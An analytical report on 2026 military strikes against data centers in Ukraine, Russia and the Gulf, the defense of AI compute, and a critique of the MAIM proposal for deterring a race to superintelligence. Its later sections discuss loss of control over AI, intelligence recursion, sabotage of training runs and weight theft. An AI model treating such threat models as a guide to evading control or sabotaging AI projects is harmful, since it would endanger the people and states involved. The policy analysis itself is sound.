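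Russia's defense ministry claimed the Ukrainian centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The joke was about ordinary people losing the internet, which weakens the ministry's military explanation.

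Ukraine's main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex runs a search engine, a cloud business, a payment service and a taxi app, so the strikes disrupted much of daily life. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that customers could not reach their money, glucose monitors used by people with diabetes had problems, and taxi and food orders failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

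The sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The immediate loss was smaller than 11% because part of the Kaluga site kept working. Most services were back by November. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customer data and had permanently lost the other 3%.

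### What the strikes did to Russian AI

Yandex owned three supercomputers, which it used to train its language models. Two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir, so within four days Ukraine had hit the buildings that housed all three.

One early report, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), republished an investigation by the science outlet T-invariant. The four computing specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Yandex cools many of its servers with filtered outside air, so a fire elsewhere in the building could have sent soot through the racks. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles that settle between the tracks on a circuit board can cause short circuits. T-invariant warned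 that cleaning could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, because they are so hard for Russia to buy.

On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines had survived undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The company had an interest in reassuring customers, and no outsider appears to have inspected the machines. But the specialists had not seen the racks either and were reasoning from the cooling design. Two weeks later, Yandex admitted that it had permanently lost customers' data, which makes its claim about the supercomputers somewhat easier to believe.

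If Yandex is right, Russian AI lost time and data center space more than it lost chips. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the supercomputers were still offline on October 26, at least two weeks after the last strike on Yandex. Displaced customers had few places left to go because they had already filled nearly 90% of Russia's available cloud resources. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reports growing demand for space in Kazakhstan and says Russian authorities are considering underground data centers.

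The strike at Balakovo affected future capacity because it hit a data center still under construction. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and a major AI developer, was building the center, which was to be the country's biggest. A senior Sberbank executive confirmed the hit. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that, according to the regional governor, the drone attack on the city also damaged several residential buildings and killed one person.

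KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the October strikes as apparently aimed at Russian AI, while Kyiv explained them as retaliation. AI may have been the target, since Yandex and Sberbank lead the field in Russia. But they also own many of the largest data centers, so a campaign against the wider economy would probably have chosen similar targets.

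The effect on AI worldwide was minimal. The three Yandex machines had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them when they entered the world rankings in 2021. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than four times as many chips, of a newer and much faster type. A university close to the Kremlin has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

### A separate threshold, or one more target?

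The governments involved mostly treated data centers like any other target. When Russia said it had hit the Ukrsibbank site, its ministry also listed five power plants and a substation among that night's targets, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026). Ukraine's president said that Russia had fired 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones, and that at least 600,000 people had lost electricity. After the September strikes, Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that all infrastructure would remain at risk until the war ended.

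Ukraine's choice of retaliation is the best evidence for the opposite view. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, notes that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to big Russian businesses for months but had not targeted data centers. It began attacking them only after Russia had hit several Ukrainian ones. This looks like a loose rule of reciprocity, under which each side could attack a kind of target once the other had. It was much weaker than a red line, since Ukraine is not known to have warned Russia that it would respond to strikes on data centers by attacking Russian ones. Ukraine may also have wanted to hit Yandex anyway and used retaliation as a justification.

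Ukraine's retaliation in kind did not stop Russia's attacks on data centers. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, counts five Ukrainian sites struck in October, based on the defense ministry's reports. At least one strike after the Yandex attacks was among the most destructive of the exchange. Datagroup said that a ballistic missile completely destroyed the equipment and infrastructure at one of its centers on October 19, and that operations there could not be restored (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). Russia might have struck more often if Ukraine had not retaliated, but there is no way to check.

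These cases are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a peacetime strike on a frontier AI site. Washington and Kyiv were already using force against the attacker, so they did not have to decide whether the loss of a data center justified starting a military campaign, as a government at peace would. As far as anyone has reported, none of the sites was training a frontier model, and a government might react much more strongly to the destruction of a project that it believed would decide its military future. The strikes do show that a state at war will attack commercial computing without publicly proving that the particular building serves the enemy's forces, despite the legal limits on such targets.

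### Why data centers are hard to defend and replace

The average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, and those used for frontier AI can be much larger. They are mostly above ground and hard to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts them with American B-1 bombers, which the United States flew out of Britain in October.

An attacker can disable a data center without reaching the chips. Cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Fences, guards and cameras were meant for intruders on the ground. Damage from a small hit can also spread, as the water damage at Amazon's sites showed.

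Moving data centers underground is expensive and slow. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, cites an American bunker developer who estimates that a hardened underground facility costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as an ordinary building. At that price, an average data center would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The developer sells bunkers, so he has a commercial interest in these figures. He expects underground construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. For a company filling the building with AI chips worth far more than $200 million, that delay may matter more than the price. A bunker is also harder to cool, maintain and expand.

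Air defense is the main alternative. Jesse Marks, who writes about the region, argues that computing sites are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. On this view, the sites were exposed partly because governments treated them as ordinary commercial property. That policy criticism is fair, but interceptors are scarce, and a battery guarding a data center is unavailable elsewhere.

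Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies of the data in another region. The events of 2026 support his view. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites in September, and most of Amazon's customers recovered because they had copies or could still reach their data.

Copies would protect an AI developer less completely. A saved training run would survive a missile if it was stored elsewhere, but continuing it would take another cluster of similar size. Yandex could move its supercomputers because they were three independent machines with 1,000 to 1,600 chips each. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips needs well over 100 megawatts, while Yandex's largest data center, at Kaluga, had a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*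 (2026). A developer with several very large sites could restart within days if it was willing to interrupt other work. One with most of its chips in one place might have to wait for repairs, which at Yandex could take six months.

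## Who would defend AI compute hosted in Gulf states?

The Gulf states would have to provide most of the defense themselves. The United States keeps troops and air defenses in the region, but it has promised less in writing than its presence suggests. Its firmest known pledge covers Qatar, while the largest AI project in the Gulf is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### What the Gulf states are building

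The main Gulf project is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, but G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. An American promise to protect American-owned data centers might therefore not cover it.

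Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, HUMAIN, aims for 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, puts the combined plans of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. He adds that Gulf governments often supply the capital, which leaves American companies with less to lose if a site is destroyed.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in exchange for advanced chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips each to G42 and HUMAIN, subject to security and reporting rules. On July 10, 2026, it exempted the Emirati government, G42, and American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon and xAI, from needing licenses for AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and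 military equipment*). The UAE became the first Arab state to get this trusted export status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata).

The published terms are mainly about keeping the technology away from China. They don't settle who would shoot down an Iranian missile.

### What Washington has promised each host

| Host | Main commitment | What the United States undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Executive order, September 2025 | To treat an armed attack as a threat to its own peace and security, and respond by military means if necessary |
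| Bahrain | Security agreement, 2023 | To meet at once at senior level and decide on a response to outside aggression |
| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Closer defense cooperation; the White House summary mentions no duty to respond to an attack |
| UAE | "Major defense partner" status, 2024 | Joint training, exercises and military cooperation |

President Trump signed the Qatar order three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha. The order, published by the White House as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, covers "any armed attack on the territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" of Qatar. No Arab country had received such an explicit guarantee before, but the next president could easily reverse it, as CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out.

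A missile that hit an American-owned data center in Doha would also hit Qatari territory, so the order would apply whoever owned the building. The order's reference to critical infrastructure might also cover a cyberattack that wrecked the site's cooling or power supply, if the damage was grave enough to count as an armed attack. The order would almost certainly not cover theft of model weights. Even after a missile strike, the president could choose sanctions instead of force.

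Bahrain's agreement is weaker because it promises only a meeting, with no set outcome. It also covers aggression against the country's territory, so ownership of the data center again makes no difference. The Saudi summary is too vague to show whether the agreement would cover a data center, and the UAE's status includes no promise to respond to any attack. But the UAE hosts American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Stargate site. A strike that killed some of them would give Washington a much stronger reason to respond than anything in the partnership.

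American officials have added general assurances. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would do nothing in its dealings with Iran to undermine its Gulf allies' security, according to Al-Monitor's *Rubio says U.S. won't do anything that would undermine Gulf security* (2026). This assurance falls well short of a promise to defend them. By September, Qatar and the UAE were saying that the region could not depend on the United States alone, according to Euronews' *Qatar and UAE say Gulf cannot rely on US alone* (2026).

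### Iran's threats

In April 2026, a month after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra.

On July 21 Iran struck Amazon's site in Bahrain for a second time. Iran said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region if the war escalated again.

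Rezaei repeated the threat in an interview that CNN aired on November 30. He said that if Trump resumed military action, Iran would strike data centers that American companies are building in the region and cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he added (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

Stephen N R notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do this. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and the first phase of Stargate UAE is worth less than 5% of that. Falling share prices could multiply the loss, but the crash Rezaei predicted, worse than that of 1929, would need a much larger cause.

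No American official appears to have publicly answered the threat to data centers by early December. The closest to an answer was Trump's remark to Axios, a day before the broadcast, that nobody should attack Iran again until Israel had formed a stable government. If he keeps to that, Iran's condition for attacking won't be met for now. The remark doesn't indicate what the United States would do if a data center were hit.

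Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, argues that Rezaei was addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, to make those governments press the United States not to attack. 文远 (2026) reports his argument in *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, an article in China's Global Times.

### New plans and higher premiums

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian attacks. By September they expected to replace most of the single 10-square-mile campus with a network of data centers across the country, sources told Reuters. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection against air attack. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside the northern mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned and it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish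 what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

War insurance premiums in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the war began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). At that rate, insuring all $30 billion of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion, if anyone would sell that much cover. Insurers have lowered the amounts they will cover, and some have turned down certain risks.

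The Carnegie team also modeled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The UAE ranked first before the team accounted for the war, largely because a typical project there takes about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. A short war that delayed construction by six months would leave the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A longer war that delayed it by a year would leave the UAE 7.8% behind and in sixth place.

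Nine months after the fighting started, the United States was still blockading Iran's ports, so the second scenario now looks closer to the truth. The model may also understate the damage because it assumes war premiums of 0.5% or 1% of capital spending a year, far below the 5% quoted after the war broke out. The paper calls these estimates highly uncertain.

### Stopping drones and missiles

Air defenses worked well in 2026, but not well enough to reliably protect any one building from a determined attack. Soliman reports that by May 6 Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". But about 5% of the drones got through, and at that rate an attacker who sends 20 at one site has about a 64% chance of landing at least one. Common estimates put the price of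 an Iranian Shahed drone at no more than $50,000, so 20 would cost at most $1 million.

Soliman's figures describe national defenses, and a dedicated battery beside the data center could improve the odds. A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, about 3% of the price of Stargate UAE's first phase. The shortage of interceptors is a bigger obstacle than the price. Guns, jammers and cheap interceptor drones can stop many Shaheds but not a ballistic missile.

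Splitting the chips among several sites limits what a single hit can destroy. It also gives the defenders more places to guard, each with its own power supply and network links, and makes it harder to train one model across all the chips. Splitting them is much less of a problem for serving customers, which is what Stargate UAE is mainly meant to do.

Hardening a data center can mean adding blast-resistant walls and spare cooling, or putting the whole site underground. Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that little can be done to protect data centers from bombs, since they are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment. Spare cooling and power equipment would still help if a drone damaged only part of a site.

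The main cost of building underground comes from the extra construction time. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life. If the loss grew in proportion to size, a 1-gigawatt cluster would lose about $5.5 billion, enough to buy several Patriot batteries.

Keeping copies in another region is cheap, but customers can resume work there only if the company has reserved enough spare chips, which is expensive. Every extra copy of the weights also gives a thief another place to steal them from.

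### Hackers and insiders

None of those physical defenses would stop somebody from copying a model or tampering with it. In October the chairman of an Emirati parliamentary committee on defense said the authorities had arrested hundreds of members of Iranian sleeper cells (Harisi, 2026, *UAE 'better prepared' for war than when US conflict with Iran began*). This matters even if none of them worked in data centers, because a cluster of this size employs many builders, electricians, cleaners and guards, often through contractors, and an agent in any of these jobs could report on the layout or plug in a device.

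The war has made this harder to manage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say some developers in the region have relaxed their in-person work rules because of the danger. If more engineers administer machines remotely, an intruder has more accounts and connections to attack. Dispersal adds to the problem because each new site needs its own trusted staff.

The host government itself might steal model weights. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes a military takeover of the site, and few private companies could refuse a request from the security services of the country they operate in. The UAE has strong reasons not to steal from its partners, since it would lose its supply of chips. But a government might decide differently if it feared that the United States was about to abandon it or cut off its access to American models.

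The surest protection against theft is to keep frontier weights out of the region and run older or smaller models there. But this would undercut the purpose of Stargate UAE, which Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

Soliman's case for Gulf data centers rests partly on speed. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from South Asia to the Gulf and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for the American East Coast. That difference matters for live speech, but a user who waits several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice it. Developers could therefore serve many Gulf customers' hardest requests from elsewhere, if the host states accepted that their own data would leave the country. This would do little to protect the Gulf data centers from missiles, because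 their chips would still be valuable targets.

### An explicit guarantee

The United States could promise to respond to an attack on particular Gulf data centers, whoever owned them. It did something similar for shipping in 1987, when it put 11 Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and escorted them through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. That October, a missile hit one of the tankers, the Sea Isle City, in Kuwaiti waters. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later.

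The tanker case suggests that Washington will fight over commercial property once it has publicly taken responsibility for it. But the flag didn't prevent the attack, so such a promise has limits. A similar guarantee for data centers would be easy to announce, but it could commit the United States to fighting Iran again over a building that could be insured or rebuilt. It would also do nothing about covert theft, where the United States might not know whom to punish.

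### Does hosting extend American deterrence?

Supporters of hosting AI compute in the Gulf can argue that a large American presence deters attackers and gives Gulf governments a reason to stay aligned with the United States. The second claim has better evidence. In May, after two months of Iranian attacks, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war when it loosened its chip rules in July. If the United States had refused to sell chips to the Gulf, China would have been the obvious alternative supplier, though it has few advanced chips to spare.

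The tie has limits. The UAE has tried to keep channels open to Tehran while strengthening military links with the United States and Israel, according to RFE/RL's *UAE Seeks To Ease Tensions With Iran While Deepening Military Ties*.

The evidence on deterrence is worse. Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site twice, even though Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. CNN reported that the United States responded to Iran's attacks by striking an Iranian data center, but the article gives no details, and RUSI's earlier commentary did not describe American strikes on Iranian digital sites as retaliation. If CNN is right, the United States, like Ukraine, has retaliated in kind for attacks on data centers, though neither case shows what would happen in peacetime.

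Critics see the data centers as a liability. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned them into targets by making investment in them a loyalty test and then using them for military work. An adversary could also see them as a less risky way to hurt American AI than an attack on American soil, which would almost certainly bring a military response.

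The best peacetime precedent supports this worry. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly knocked out about half the country's oil production. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. Trump imposed more sanctions and sent troops and air defenses to Saudi Arabia, but he did not order a strike on Iran. The facilities mattered more to the world economy than any Gulf data center does today, but they belonged to a Saudi company and the attack killed no Americans. A strike that killed OpenAI or Oracle engineers in Abu Dhabi would put far more pressure on a president to use force.

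## Could the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

Threats of sabotage could probably slow a race to superintelligence, but they are unlikely to stop a government determined to win one. Supporters have a good answer to the objection that these threats work differently from nuclear deterrence, but they have not shown how a state would recognize when to attack, or how it could hold a rival back for more than a few years.

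### The argument for MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in March 2025. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces.
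2. A state that rushed and lost control of its AI would endanger every other state as well as itself.
3. A bid for AI dominance therefore threatens rivals' survival whether it succeeds or fails.
4. Rivals can disable such a project, because frontier training depends on large, visible data centers and poorly guarded networks.
5. They will do so, using "maiming attacks", rather than wait for the leader to turn a finished superintelligence on them.
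6. A state that expects this response will not make the bid.

The clearest example of a destabilizing project in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. A rival only a few months behind could then fall too far behind to catch up.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses that restraint as a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

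V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 50% chance of success needs a prize worth 102. With a 10% chance, it needs one worth 910. Each side can therefore discourage an attack by making its own weapons hard to destroy. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and this source of restraint disappears.

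In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD effective, including an unmistakable trigger, clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation, and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test because under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before anyone has won, so it doesn't need the ability to retaliate afterwards.

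That is a good reply, but success then depends entirely on attacking at the right time and doing enough damage. Under MAD, neither side had to decide when a rival's research had gone too far.

### Theft as a defensive move

MAIM's escalation ladder has five rungs. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building and where. It then turns to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or training data, or hackers degrade the training run. If these fail, it can launch overt cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. The fourth rung is physical strikes on data centers, which MAIM's proponents treat as a last resort. The fifth is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

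The ladder doesn't include weight theft, but theft could serve the same purpose as sabotage. Rivals fear the gap between their own AI and the leader's, and a stolen copy narrows it. For this reason, a reader defending MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article called theft "arguably a type of maiming attack".

American law treats the theft of model weights as a crime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. Washington could not easily adopt both positions. If it accepted MAIM's reasoning, Beijing could describe the theft of an American model as a restrained answer to an American bid for dominance. If it promised severe penalties for theft, it would discourage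 one of the mildest steps a frightened rival could take and make harsher ones relatively more attractive.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so security would have to stop criminals without shutting out major states. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that anyone who favors MAIM might oppose SL5 security, because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. Such a compromise is getting harder to achieve, because AI models now make hacking skill so easy to obtain that defenses weak enough to admit Chinese intelligence may soon admit a criminal gang as well.

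### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors expect rivals to threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone endorses the idea, and propose ways to make this less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would also build data centers far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, would check that a site was providing ordinary services, not supporting a bid for dominance. States would avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

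The promise not to harden data centers would be the most difficult for governments to keep. Officials in the UAE and Russia considered building data centers underground after the attacks of 2026. Although they did so in wartime, their reaction suggests that a state responds to attacks on its computing by protecting it. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening as evidence of hostile intent, but a government that had just suffered sabotage would see it as a sensible precaution.

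David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that the argument for inspections is circular. States are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish violations that they can't detect without inspections. He thinks they could avoid this only by threatening other assets, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can start with ordinary spying and grow into formal verification. This is plausible while AI companies' security remains poor, but spies would learn less as security improved.

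### Could a rival see the danger coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could follow a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a new algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though they were watching China's AI industry closely. Progress may also come in bursts, and spies would have to cover many laboratories. A spy sent to monitor a project could also steal its secrets, so monitoring would raise tensions.

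Arnold worries that the United States could err in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design and fail to act until it was too late.

False alarms would accumulate. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. If Chinese intelligence had a 5% chance each year of mistaking any one laboratory's ordinary work for a bid for dominance, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a year across twelve laboratories would be about 46%. Officials would check an alarm before acting on it, but they would fear that delay could be fatal.

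Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They're right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but MAIM makes it more dangerous in one respect, because governments would prepare attacks in advance and treat certain readings of ambiguous evidence as grounds for launching them. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

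Events in 2026 support the skeptics. A foreign intelligence service looking for signs of an intelligence recursion would want the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research, and would have to steal it.

### When would a state act?

AI research advances by small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event. MIRI expects AI to take over research gradually, so a government could move toward an intelligence recursion without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. An earlier red line around models that could make a recursion possible would be hard to apply because AI tends to improve at many things at once. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research. Developers also can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and it may gain new abilities after training.

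Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, since disrupting "a huge fleet of AIs" that was designing its own successors would clearly be justified. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tried to test the threshold.

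The second answer shows that a threat can work when the size of the response, or the exact trigger for it, is uncertain. But a vague threat is much easier to enforce against a visible act than a hidden one. Everyone would know whether a cyberattack had blacked out half of the United States, while the two governments might disagree about whether an intelligence recursion was happening.

Their example also supports their critics' argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, as a reason to think that rivals could themselves deter maiming attacks. If that ambiguous threat has protected the American power grid, it might protect American data centers too. China would then attack them only if it believed that losing the race was worse than risking nuclear war.

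Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, early and limited sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it. That may be true of a general fear of sabotage, but a warning requires a known attacker. Large training runs fail many times a day for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realize that a failure was a warning. To make the warning clear, the attacker would have to admit to the sabotage, and would then face retaliation.

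### Could a project finish before anyone stopped it?

The threat of sabotage would give a government a reason to develop superintelligence quickly and secretly, though supporters of the threat hope to discourage both. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

Abecassis suggested that an intelligence recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of one and superintelligence. If the warning time proved too short, states could agree on earlier red lines once they had inspections.

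The usefulness of threatening sabotage depends heavily on how fast a recursion runs. If it took two weeks, a rival would probably miss it. If it took ten years, the rival could copy or steal the advances along the way and might never face a decisive disadvantage, so it would have little reason to attack. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would give China time to notice and still leave it something to fear. MAIM works best in that range, which its proponents have good reason to consider likely, but the threat would be much less useful if the recursion were faster or slower.

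### How much could sabotage achieve?

Critics at RAND argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training is concentrated in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that it relies on fragile chip supply chains.

Each side is describing a different task. An attacker might need to disable only a few buildings to interrupt one frontier training run, but to keep a country from starting another, it would have to disable most of the country's large clusters or block its supply of chips for years. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex illustrate the difference. They hit the buildings that housed all three of the company's supercomputers, but Yandex says the machines survived.

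Attacking the United States would also be much more dangerous for China than attacking Russia was for Ukraine, which was already fighting for its survival. Delaney notes that if China fired long-range missiles at the United States, Washington would seemingly be unable to tell that they were not nuclear. China could avoid this problem by using hackers or hired saboteurs, but they would do less damage.

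Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay AI projects, since developers can restart from a saved copy and Stuxnet destroyed only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. There were only a few games, and players' choices are weak evidence of what real hackers could do.

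A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose success is worth V to a government, the project costs C, and sabotage has probability p of stopping it. A government that weighed only expected gains would go ahead if (1 − p)V exceeded C. If it valued superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it. MAIM's premises imply that V is enormous, since the winner would gain lasting dominance and avoid being dominated by a rival.

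Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Deterring it would require some further punishment. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on attacks on targets outside the AI project, at a much higher risk of war. A cautious government might still hold back when its chance of failure was below the threshold the formula implies, particularly if it feared losing control of the AI it was building.

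Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if a rival raced anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These are reasonable arguments that MAIM would slow a race and make it somewhat safer, but they don't rebut the objection that a determined state would keep going.

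### Efficient training would remove the target

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage would not last even if it worked at first. Better algorithms and chips keep shrinking the cluster a developer needs, and better distributed training methods would let developers divide the work among many sites.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which suggests roughly how long the targets would last. At that rate, a model that requires 100,000 chips today would require about 17,000 of the same chips in a year and fewer than 3,000 in two years, assuming training takes as long. A state could hide 3,000 chips in an ordinary commercial building. Sabotage that slowed research would slow this decline too, but academics and companies outside the targeted projects would keep finding better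 methods.

Supporters of MAIM largely accept this point. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which first proposed MAIM, suggests that AI-assisted inspection could help once development requires fewer chips. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late to help.

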